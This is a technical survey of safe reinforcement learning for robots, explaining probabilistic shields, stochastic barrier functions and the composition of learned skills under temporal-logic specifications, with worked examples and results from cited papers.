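Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two tasks: driving to a goal among pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations have more than 40 dimensions, and exact methods for computing the safe set work only up to about six, so they trained a fallback policy and used it in two filters. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter, which relies on a learned value function, had some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter.

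With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods. On the circle, the car learned faster and reached a higher final reward with the simulation-based filter, perhaps because it spent no time on attempts that ended at the wall. These results support the theorem's conclusion but don't test it exactly, since neither filter is known to be perfect.

Pranger and Könighofer found a larger benefit in a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. They computed a shield that allows no risk, whatever the opponent does. On average over five runs, the shielded robot quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little reward.

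The theorem assumes a perfect filter, and combined shields make this condition harder to meet because local shields are often stricter than a central one. In the pressure-plate task, for example, the ordinary local shields exclude the best safe behaviour. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can reach the best safe reward if at least one certified contract permits the best safe policy.

The theorem also assumes that the task policy learns with the filter in place. If a designer adds a shield to task parts that are already trained, their value functions don't account for it, so they can still lead the robot to places like the side passage, where the shield prevents it from delivering the parcel. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy kept proposing actions that the filter rejected, and the machine moved back and forth. Further training with the shield in place can correct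 such behaviour, and the robot remains safe while it learns.

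## Why bounded failure probabilities do not combine like hard rules

A classical shield rules out even very unlikely violations, which can leave a robot with very few permitted actions, so designers often accept a small probability of failure instead. Parts then combine less reliably, because a risk threshold limits the total probability of failure over all possible runs. Two parts can each use up the whole threshold in different runs, so their combination can exceed it.

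### A lift that stops at one of two floors

Heck and colleagues show the problem with a small example, adapted here to the delivery robot. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor, each with probability 0.5. On either floor, the robot can take a ramp, which is safe, or the stairs, where it always falls. The risk threshold is 0.5.

| Policy | On the first floor | On the second floor | Probability of a fall |
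|---|---|---|---|
| A | stairs | ramp | 0.5 |
| B | ramp | stairs | 0.5 |
| A on the first floor, B on the second | stairs | stairs | 1 |

A and B both meet the threshold, but the controller that switches between them always falls. If the robot instead tossed a coin before entering the lift and then followed A or B throughout, it would fall in half of its runs and still meet the threshold. The switching controller exceeds the threshold because its choice of policy depends on where the lift stopped.

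Any history of the switching controller, including the probabilities with which it chose its actions, could have come from A or B alone, a property Heck and colleagues call *history mixing*. Each failing run therefore has the same probability as it has under A or B, so the combined controller fails with at most the sum of their failure probabilities. For a hard safety property, both probabilities are 0, so their sum is 0 and history mixing preserves the guarantee. For two policies that each fail half the time, the sum is 1, and the combined controller in the example does always fail. With 20 floors and 20 policies, each taking the stairs on a different floor, every policy falls in only 5% of its runs, but the combination still always falls.

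### What the union bound gives

This sum is a case of the *union bound*, which holds for any two events, whether or not they are independent:

$$P(E_1 \text{ or } E_2) \;\le\; P(E_1) + P(E_2)$$

Adding the bounds is most useful when a single policy faces two hazards. If a policy falls in at most 2% of its runs and hits a person in at most 1%, then at most 3% of its runs contain either accident. A designer can use the same sum to divide an overall threshold among several hazards.

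However, both probabilities have to belong to the same policy. Suppose an engineer has verified that one policy falls in at most 2% of its runs and that another hits a person in at most 1%. The engineer doesn't know how often the first policy hits people or how often the second one falls. A controller that switches between them may fall or hit someone in far more than 3% of its runs.

Switching can also create histories that neither part would produce alone, and then the sum for history mixing is no longer a valid bound. In the building with two corridors, that sum is 0, but the robot can still fall. To apply the union bound, the engineer has to verify the combined controller against each hazard. Similarly, to add up risks along a chain of skills, the engineer needs a bound for each skill that holds from wherever the previous one stopped.

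### No shield can do everything a classical shield does

A classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield does both.

The proof for a threshold of 0.5 uses the lift. Policy C takes the stairs on both floors, and the proof depends on what a shield does when C proposes the stairs on the first floor.

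- If the shield replaces the action, it also replaces it when the robot follows policy A, because A and C have behaved identically up to that point. But A meets the threshold, so the shield has interfered with a safe policy.
- If the shield permits the action, C already falls in half of all runs. The shield must then stop C from taking the stairs on the second floor. But B behaves exactly like C in the runs that go there, so the shield interferes with B, which also meets the threshold.

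Adding a random step before the lift extends the proof to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, suppose the robot falls immediately with probability 0.05, enters the lift with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes safely. Its total probability of falling is then at most 0.1 exactly when it falls in at most half of the runs that use the lift.

The theorem depends on what a shield can observe. As Heck and colleagues define it, a shield receives the history of the current run and the policy's current proposal, but not what the policy would have done on the other floor. An engineer who can inspect whole policies can calculate each one's failure probability in advance and reject only the unsafe ones. But the engineer must then repeat the calculation for every policy, including every intermediate policy during training, and shields are attractive mainly because they avoid this.

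### Shields that judge each action separately

A common practical approach is the *δ-shield*. It permits an action if the lowest risk the robot can achieve afterward is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest risk achievable from the current state. An additive version limits the difference between the two risks instead.

Suppose a corridor has three wet patches, and the robot has a 0.1 probability of falling on each one it crosses. It can go around the first two but not the third. The risk threshold is 0.2, and a δ-shield permits actions that at most double the risk.

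At the first patch, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. Crossing raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield permits crossing. The same calculation applies at the second patch, so the shield permits crossing again. A robot that crosses all three patches falls with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the threshold. With ten avoidable patches instead of two, the probability would be 0.69. The calculation at each patch assumes that the robot will minimize its risk from then on, but the shield does not enforce this.

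The same shield can also be too strict. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, twice that risk is also zero, so the shield permits no risk. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any such multiple, a δ-shield blocks actions in some problems where every policy meets the threshold. In other problems, it permits a choice that no safe policy could make.

### Keeping an account of risk

A shield can instead keep a running total. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q_min(s,d) be the lowest that is achievable after the choice d, which may be random. The *incurred risk* of a history is

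$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

where Pr(h_k) is the probability of reaching the k-th step of this history. An *optimistic shield* permits a choice as long as the total stays at or below the threshold minus V_min at the start.

In the corridor, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first patch uses 0.09. The robot reaches the second patch with probability 0.9, so crossing it would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171 and exceeding the allowance. The shield therefore makes the robot go around the second patch, and the robot falls in 19% of runs.

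This way of counting risk fails when the risk lies on different branches. In the lift example, the allowance is 0.5, and taking the stairs on either floor uses all of it. Since the robot visits only one floor in each run, the total never exceeds the allowance, so the shield permits the stairs on both floors. The shield's calculation assumes the policy would have made the safest choices in every run that did not happen.

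An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the robot's behaviour so far is consistent with some safe policy. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues list it among the shields that are guaranteed safe, although their theorem proves only this weaker property.

A *pessimistic shield* assumes the opposite, that the policy makes the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It permits extra risk only after the robot has been sufficiently safer than the most dangerous policy. In the corridor, the most dangerous policy falls with probability 0.271, and the robot has to lower this by 0.071. Going around the first patch lowers it by 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, and the shield then lets the robot cross the second. Crossing the first patch with probability 0.5 would give a reduction of only about 0.04, so the pessimistic shield blocks that choice, while the optimistic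 shield permits it.

The pessimistic shield does enforce the threshold. In the lift example, it never permits the stairs, because it assumes the policy takes them on the other floor. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones, so the robot gained nothing from the risk threshold.

### Dividing the risk, and why two shields cannot be merged

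A *saturated* shield is safe but would become unsafe if it permitted any additional policy. One saturated shield for the lift permits the stairs only on the first floor, and another permits them only on the second. A third permits the stairs with probability up to 0.3 on the first floor and 0.7 on the second. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield. There are usually many, and none is the most permissive, so the designer has to decide where the robot may take risks.

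The *join* of two shields permits whatever either of them permits. Joining the first two shields in this example lets the robot take the stairs on both floors, so it can fall in every run even though each shield is safe on its own. This cannot happen with a hard rule, because there is a single most permissive safe shield, and the join of any two safe shields permits only what that shield permits. Permitting only what both shields permit is safe for both hard rules and bounded failure probabilities.

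A designer can build a permissive shield from a log of earlier runs. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds the logged choices one at a time. After each addition, it recalculates the highest failure probability of any policy the shield permits, and discards the addition if that probability exceeds the threshold. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log, so in the lift example it will permit whichever staircase comes first.

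The procedure can also run while the robot is working, updating the shield after every episode. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time the robot proposes it, but may allow it in the next episode. Updating the shield at every step would remove this delay but break the guarantee. Suppose the initial shield permits only the ramps. If the lift stops on the first floor and the robot proposes the stairs there, adding that choice gives a safe shield, so the robot takes the stairs and falls. The same happens with the second-floor stairs if the lift stops there instead. Each updated shield is safe, but the lift determines which one the robot uses, just as it determined the choice between policies A and B.

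If the shield is updated only between episodes, it stays fixed during each one, so every episode meets the threshold. But the threshold does not cover the whole series. With a threshold of 5% per episode, the probability of at least one fall in 100 episodes can be as high as 99.4%.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone delivery tasks. The table gives the results for a policy that maximizes reward without regard to safety. Each cell shows the probability of failure, followed by the share of the policy's actions that the shield permitted. The local shield is an additive δ-shield, the online shield learns between episodes, and the offline shield is built from a log of a million steps.

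| Task | Threshold | No shield | Classical | Local | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Battery | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone task | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

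In two of these cases, the local shield had almost no effect and the policy broke the threshold. In a third, the local shield was as strict as the classical shield. In the large drone task, it did better than the shields with a guarantee, but a designer could not have known this without calculating the result for that policy. The online and offline shields kept to the threshold and permitted more than the classical shield in all four cases.

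They helped much less with a policy that acted at random. In the small drone task, they permitted about 72% of its actions, the same as the classical shield, probably because they store entire histories and a random policy seldom repeats one. A version that uses only the current state permitted 81% at a threshold of 20%. But for the reward-maximizing policy in the same task, this simpler version permitted only 24%, compared with 66% for the offline shield.

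The shields used moderate computing resources. Even the online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second, and none of the shields increased memory use by more than 500 megabytes. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Building a classical shield requires knowing only what can happen, whereas building a shield with a risk threshold also requires the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shield for models that give a range of possible values for each probability.

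Their shield requires the robot to plan its risks in advance. Along with each action a, the robot declares a *violation budget* v(s′) for every state s′ it might reach next. This budget is the probability of failure it may still incur from there, and it cannot be lower than the calculated bound on the risk that the robot can achieve from that state. If y is the robot's current budget, the shield permits the action when

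$$\sup_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu}\big[v(s')\big] \;\le\; y$$

where μ ranges over all the transition probabilities that the model allows for this action. The expected next budget must therefore not exceed the current one, even in the worst case. The initial budget is the risk threshold.

In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. It may declare budgets of 1 for the first floor and 0 for the second, which suits policy A, or 0 and 1, which suits policy B. It cannot declare 1 and 1, because the average would be 1, which exceeds 0.5. The shield can therefore run either safe policy unchanged and still stop policy C. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the declared budgets give the shield information about the other floor before the lift stops. The disadvantage is that the task policy must declare budgets, which existing policies usually do not do.

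Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules meets the threshold for all probabilities in the given ranges. They also prove that for every safe policy, some policy that follows the rules earns nearly as much reward. The difference in reward disappears if the bound on the lowest achievable risk is exact. When the shield observes only a simplified version of the state, the second result also requires that the simplified history determine the full one.

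The method can get the ranges by trying each action many times in a simulator and calculating a confidence interval for each transition probability. The union bound then gives the confidence that all the intervals are correct. For 95% overall confidence with 1,000 transitions, for example, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.00005. This confidence is separate from the risk threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the probability that any interval is wrong or that the robot fails in a given run is at most 10%.

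Sampling alone cannot prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. The designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

In experiments on three kinds of simulated task, the robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields based on single estimates of the probabilities often did not when samples were small or moderate. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. The measured safety rates are less informative than the theorem because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even 15 episodes without a violation would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 18% on the failure probability.

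A robot without a simulator has to learn the probabilities while it works. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the robot knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The robot records what happens, and every 1,000 episodes the method updates the estimated probabilities and calculates a new shield. The shield permits an action if the robot could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the safest one and any that are almost as safe.

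The paper proves no bound on the overall failure probability, and the usual arguments for one do not apply to its design. Like a δ-shield, its shield ignores risks the robot has already taken. During training, the robot also takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. Without this exploration, a shield that is strict early in training could stop the robot from ever discovering that an action is safe.

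Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. They explain that explored states had narrower probability ranges, which made them look safer than unexplored ones, so the shield kept the aircraft on a mediocre route it had already explored.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also mattered. In one task, the robot first chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the risky road, and it failed in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never failed. In another task, the robot had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Looking ahead 6, 100 and 200 steps gave failure rates of 47.1%, 4.0%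 and 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3 and then to 1.2.

### Barrier functions and unlimited noise

Barrier functions raise the same issue for machines that move continuously. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended them to random disturbances. It claimed that the machine would stay safe with probability 1 if the *average* rate of change of the barrier function h satisfied an inequality like the one used without noise.

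*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved this guarantee with a point that moves at random, by Brownian motion. Let h be the point's position x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The average rate of change of h is 0, which satisfies the inequality 0 ≥ −x everywhere in the safe set. But a point that starts at x = 1 and moves with a variance of 1 per second has a 32% chance of leaving the safe set within one second, and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

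The original proof divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and handled the intervals one by one. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period that follows, however short. The intervals then have no length, so the proof cannot continue past the first crossing.

The 2020 paper made the same claim for *reciprocal* barriers, such as 1/h, which grow without limit at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues give a new proof that this claim is correct. But the condition is much harder to meet. If μ is the average rate of change of h and σ is the strength of the noise in h, it requires

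$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{h} \;\ge\; -h^2\,\alpha(h)$$

where α is the same kind of function as in the inequality without noise. Close to the edge, the controller has to push the machine back with a strength of about σ²/h. With σ = 1, this is about 100 at h = 0.01 and 1,000 at h = 0.001. A force that grows more slowly may not be enough even if it has no upper limit. For example, So and colleagues show that with constant noise and a push of 1/√h, the machine still reaches the edge with positive probability. Real motors have a maximum force, so they cannot satisfy this condition if the noise persists all the way to the edge.

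Other work therefore aims for a probability instead of certainty. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a barrier function for estimating the probability that the machine stays in the safe set. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, consider controllers that act in separate time steps. They note that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the machine will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1, so a guarantee can cover only a limited number of steps. If the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, the machine stays safe for H steps with probability at least

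$$(1-\delta)^H$$

With δ = 0.001, this guarantees only a 37% probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second needs a δ of about 0.0000003 to guarantee a 99% probability of staying safe for an hour.

Such a small δ is hard to verify. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of the barrier's margin at the next step, Mestres and colleagues' condition requires the mean to be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero. This is about 32 standard deviations for δ = 0.001 and about 1,900 for the one-hour example. More information about the noise can lower this threshold. Mestres and colleagues also give conditions based on samples, which add a confidence level to the guarantee.

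Two such barriers can share a controller if a single action satisfies both conditions in every state. By the union bound, both then hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ at each step. Averaging two permitted actions is less reliable than in continuous time, because in discrete time the permitted actions generally do not form a convex set, even without noise (Mestres et al.).

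## Chaining learned skills to meet temporal-logic specifications

Many robots run their controllers one after another instead of combining them at every step. A delivery robot might use one learned skill to leave the storeroom, another to take the lift and a third to cross the ward. Each skill's guarantee covers only runs that begin in certain states, so a guarantee for the whole chain depends on whether each skill stops in a state that the next skill's guarantee covers.

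### From a formula to a sequence of subtasks

Engineers often write such tasks in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Suppose a robot must always avoid an obstacle O, and must reach A or B and then C. In LTL, this is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg o \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\big((a \vee b) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,c\big)$$

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The lower-case letters are *labels*, each of which is true while the robot is in the corresponding region. A standard algorithm translates the formula into an automaton like the one in the hospital robot's shield. If the regions don't overlap, this automaton has four states:

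| Current state | After entering A or B | After entering C | After entering O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Halfway | Start | Failed |
| Halfway | Halfway | Finished | Failed |
| Finished | Finished | Finished | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the start state, the robot's subtask is to reach A or B while avoiding O. After reaching either one, it must reach C, still avoiding O. A designer can train a skill for each subtask and use the automaton to determine when to switch. Since C may be harder to reach from A than from B, planners often treat the two routes separately. The plan is then a graph with four skills: start to A, start to B, A to C and B to C.

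In standard LTL, "always" also covers the time after the robot has finished its task, but many methods check a run only up to that point. To satisfy the full rule, the robot needs another skill that keeps it outside O afterwards.

An automaton of this kind can monitor any safety property written in LTL (*RECREG*, 2026), but it receives only the labels, so, like a shield, it depends on accurate information about the robot's state. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all deep-learning methods in this field use a hand-written labelling function. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, instead learn the labels from images and rewards. One of their tasks is to collect an egg and a pickaxe and then reach a door without touching lava. Their agents did almost as well as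 agents with the true labels, but a proof about the automaton would not cover lava that the learned labels miss.

### The handover condition

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill by its policy, a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. A skill has success probability p if it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p from *every* entry state. Chaining two skills is sound if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second.

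The probabilities then multiply. Wherever the first skill stops, the second succeeds from there with at least its stated probability, so nobody has to assume that failures are independent. Ten skills that each succeed with probability at least 0.99 give

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

For an overall success probability of 0.95, each of the ten skills must succeed with probability about 0.995. These figures count both running out of time and hitting the obstacle as failures. If the engineer can also show that each skill hits the obstacle with probability at most 0.001 from any entry state, the whole chain hits it with probability at most 0.01.

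An entry state has to include everything that affects the next skill, such as the robot's speed, which the labels in the formula usually leave out. Suppose the first skill gets the robot to the lift door 99% of the time, but at full speed, and the engineer has verified the second skill's 99% success rate only from a standstill. Both certificates are correct, but the chain could fail every time, so multiplying 0.99 by 0.99 doesn't give a lower bound on its success probability. The engineer can verify the second skill from a moving start, or count the first as successful only if the robot stops at the door, which may lower the first skill's success probability.

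An engineer can tolerate a few bad handovers if their frequency has a known bound. If at most 2% of each skill's runs end outside the next skill's entry set, the engineer can count those runs as failures. Each of the first nine skills then succeeds with probability at least 0.97 and the last with probability 0.99, which gives a lower bound of about 0.75 for the whole chain.

Often the engineer knows only a skill's average success over a distribution of starting states. A skill might succeed in 99% of runs from random places in a room but always fail from one doorway. If the previous skill always ends in that doorway, the chain always fails. If no starting state is more than K times as probable after a handover as it was in the test (a density ratio of at most K), the skill's failure probability is at most K times the tested one. With K = 5 at every stage, a chain of ten skills with a 1% average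 failure rate each succeeds with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) addresses this problem for a robot moving through a building of rooms. The method learns a policy and a simplified model for each room, then computes a planner that chooses among the policies. To reuse a room's guarantee, it estimates how often the robot enters through each entrance under a random planner. A planner that uses some entrances more often changes these frequencies, so the guarantee has to account for the difference.

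### Methods that prove a probability

The graph of skills comes from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan and co-authors, 2021). They proved that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows a path through the graph and completes the subtask on each edge. This makes the decomposition correct, but *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2021 work gives no formal guarantee on the probability that the learned skills succeed. The earlier method's rewards may only approximate the formula, and reinforcement learning may not find the best policy in a continuous environment.

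Even perfect training may not be enough. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each run with a number U that is zero or negative if the run violates the formula. If U* is the highest possible score, every policy satisfies

$$P(\text{formula satisfied}) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}$$

In a deterministic world, a policy that maximizes U satisfies the formula whenever some policy can. With random dynamics, maximizing average U can select a less reliable policy. For example, a policy that scores 1 in 90% of runs and violates the formula with a score of 0 in the rest averages 0.9, which beats a policy that always satisfies the formula with a score of 0.5.

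Žikelić and colleagues train each skill together with a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a function V of the state that proves how reliable the skill is. V has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every state where the skill may start.
- V is at least λ, a number greater than 1, in every unsafe state.
- Until the robot reaches its target, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step on average, wherever V is at most λ.

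Since V starts at or below 1 and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. The robot can't wander forever, because V would eventually have to become negative. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. For a chain of ten skills to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill needs a λ of almost 200. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound from the same conditions, and the improvement matters most for long chains.

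The second condition covers the handover between skills because it applies to the whole region where a skill may start, which is the target of the previous skill. The method needs a model of the dynamics, including the disturbances, and requires verifying the conditions throughout a continuous set of states. Žikelić and colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances.

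Neary and colleagues allow any learning algorithm for training the skills. In their main example, a robot must cross a labyrinth with lava in some rooms, with a success probability of at least 0.95. A high-level model represents each skill as a transition that leads to the next room with the skill's success probability and otherwise to permanent failure. An optimizer chooses a route and calculates how reliable each skill on it has to be.

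For a route of three rooms, each skill might need a success probability of 0.983. If the skill for one room reaches only 0.96 in training, the optimizer can raise the requirement for the other two to 0.995 or choose another route. In the experiments, the robot avoided rooms whose skills were hard to learn and never trained the skills it didn't need. Neary and colleagues also reused trained skills in a new environment. Before the robot had taken a step there, the model correctly predicted that the planned chain would meet its specification.

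The basic theorem already appears in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021). The later paper extends it to robots that observe only part of their state, for example through a camera. The theorem requires a minimum success probability from every entry state, but the measured probabilities come from sampled runs, which can miss a few bad entry states.

Components that run in parallel need a different argument. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines each component's contract in terms of sequences of events, then combines the components' probabilities of success into a lower bound on the whole system's probability. The contracts serve the same purpose as entry and exit sets in a chain.

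### Agents that follow formulas they have never seen

Other researchers train a single agent and test it on new formulas without further training. They report how often it succeeds but prove no bound. *Skill Machines*, by Nangue Tasse and co-authors, extends the Boolean task algebra to tasks with several stages. Li and colleagues note that it assumes the goal states are known and few enough to list.

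DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, gives the policy the whole sequence of upcoming subtasks. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current subtask. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint on the worst moment of the run, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi methods, and switches to another subtask if the current one takes too long. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on a grid of letters and on a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. Each figure averages results over four formulas, with 100 runs for each of five trained agents.

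| Test | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violations | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, existing formulas | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Letters, more complex formulas | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Zones, existing formulas | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| Zones, more complex formulas | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

The remaining runs ended with neither success nor a violation. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the formulas. DeepLTL trains on sequences up to a certain length and performs worse on longer ones, while an agent that receives one subtask at a time encounters nothing unfamiliar. GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 subtasks.

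An agent that knows only its current subtask can't prepare for the next. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a room that locks when the agent enters. If the agent can complete its first subtask inside or outside the room, but the second is outside, it has to complete the first outside too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a solution for this reason.

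To measure the problem, Jackermeier and colleagues changed the zone environment so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. They compared both earlier methods with their own, StructLTL, which represents each subtask as a short Boolean formula and lets the policy take later subtasks into account. The table shows the range of success rates across the tasks in each group, from ten trained agents with 512 runs per task.

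| Zone tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other tasks | 92–100% | 85–96% | 93–99% |
| Three tasks that require looking ahead | 49–65% | 78–89% | 92–94% |

GenZ-LTL's low scores on the last three tasks result from handover failures. The agent can complete a subtask correctly and still end in a state from which no skill can complete the next one. Multiplying the success rates of separately tested subtasks would have predicted much higher scores than those measured.

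The remedy is to count a subtask as complete only in states from which the rest of the task is still possible. The exact method of Sharpless and colleagues does this for two goals, but the skill for the first goal then depends on the second, so a designer can't reuse that skill unchanged when a different goal follows. StructLTL instead learns the dependence from examples. After training on sequences of at most two subtasks, it still did well in experiments on sequences of up to 12, but it has no guarantee of doing so.

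### Avoidance rules that outlast a subtask

Some avoidance rules end with a subtask. "Stay out of the ward until you have washed" stops applying once the robot has washed. In LTL, such a rule uses the operator U, for "until":

$$\neg o \;\mathsf{U}\; (a \wedge \mathsf{F}\,c)$$

This formula requires the robot to avoid O until it reaches A, and to reach C at some point after that. In its automaton, entering O leads to failure only from the start state. With "always avoid O", entering O leads to failure from every state.

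How long a safety rule applies affects the handover between skills. Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at x = 1, can brake at a rate of at most 1 and has to pass a checkpoint at x = 0.8. A skill that passes the checkpoint at speed 1 has completed "reach the checkpoint while avoiding the wall". But the cart needs a distance of 0.5 to stop and has only 0.2, so it will hit the wall whatever the next skill does. If the cart must also avoid the wall after the checkpoint, the first skill has to arrive there at a speed of at most 0.63.

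If a hard rule still applies after a handover, the handover must therefore happen inside a safe set for that rule. A single shield running underneath all the skills can ensure this. Without one, each skill's exit set must exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable, even if no label has registered one yet.

The risk of breaking a continuing rule also accumulates over the run. Guo and colleagues tested endless tasks in runs ten times as long as those in training. On three such tasks in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL violated the avoidance rule in 7%, 3% and 3% of runs, and DeepLTL did so in 39%, 38% and 13%. DeepLTL's much lower rates on the finite tasks would have predicted these results poorly.

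*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) builds the distinction into training. The method takes a separate safety condition from each state of the automaton, so training drops a rule as soon as it no longer applies. One learned function estimates reward and another the worst future value of the safety condition. Among actions with a positive safety estimate, the policy chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. The method learns one formula at a time, so the agent has to train again for a new task. The table gives its success rates in simulation, averaged over five trained agents with 16 runs each.

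| Robot | One goal, always avoid O | Two goals, avoid O until the first | Endless loop, always avoid O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Four-legged robot | 85% | 88% | 78% |

Two earlier methods succeeded in at most 15% of runs on any of these tasks. For the endless loop, a run counted as a success if the robot completed at least one lap and stayed safe for 1,000 steps. In a separate comparison, Manganaris and colleagues replaced the worst-moment constraint with a standard limit on total cost, and average success on the tasks with avoidance rules fell from 75% to 5%.

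They also prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy in a finite MDP with unlimited training. The theorem's constraint is on the *expected* worst value, so, as with the Hamilton-Jacobi values, it rules out violations only if the dynamics are deterministic.

### Safe-Comp and rules that are "never violated"

The boldest safety claim for chained skills comes from Safe-Comp, which Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026) present in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*. The abstract states that logical composition ensures that safety rules are "never violated", even on new tasks without additional training. The method has four steps:

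1. For each labelled region, the agent learns a *direct* skill that takes the shortest route and ignores every other region.
2. It also learns a *safe* skill for each region. From an unlabelled starting point, this skill avoids all the other labelled regions.
3. For a new subtask, the method follows the direct skill's path in the environment. If the next move would break the rule or repeat an earlier state, it substitutes the safe skill's action.
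4. A shortest-path search over the automaton and the map then chooses the order of subtasks.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate it on the formula from the beginning of this section, in a nine-room grid. The search found a 37-step path through the nearer of the two first goals, at least 20 steps shorter than the alternative. On a single reach-avoid task, the combined skill took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the safe skill and 25 for the shortest safe route.

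The paper argues only that the combined policy is safe if the safe skill is itself safe and free of dead ends and loops, which is a weaker claim than the abstract's. This is the handover condition again, because control can pass to the safe skill at any point along the direct skill's path. The safe skill has to work from all those points, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. It may not even have a valid route. For example, if the only corridor to C passes through B, the safe skill can't reach C, because it has to avoid B even when the task permits the robot to go there.

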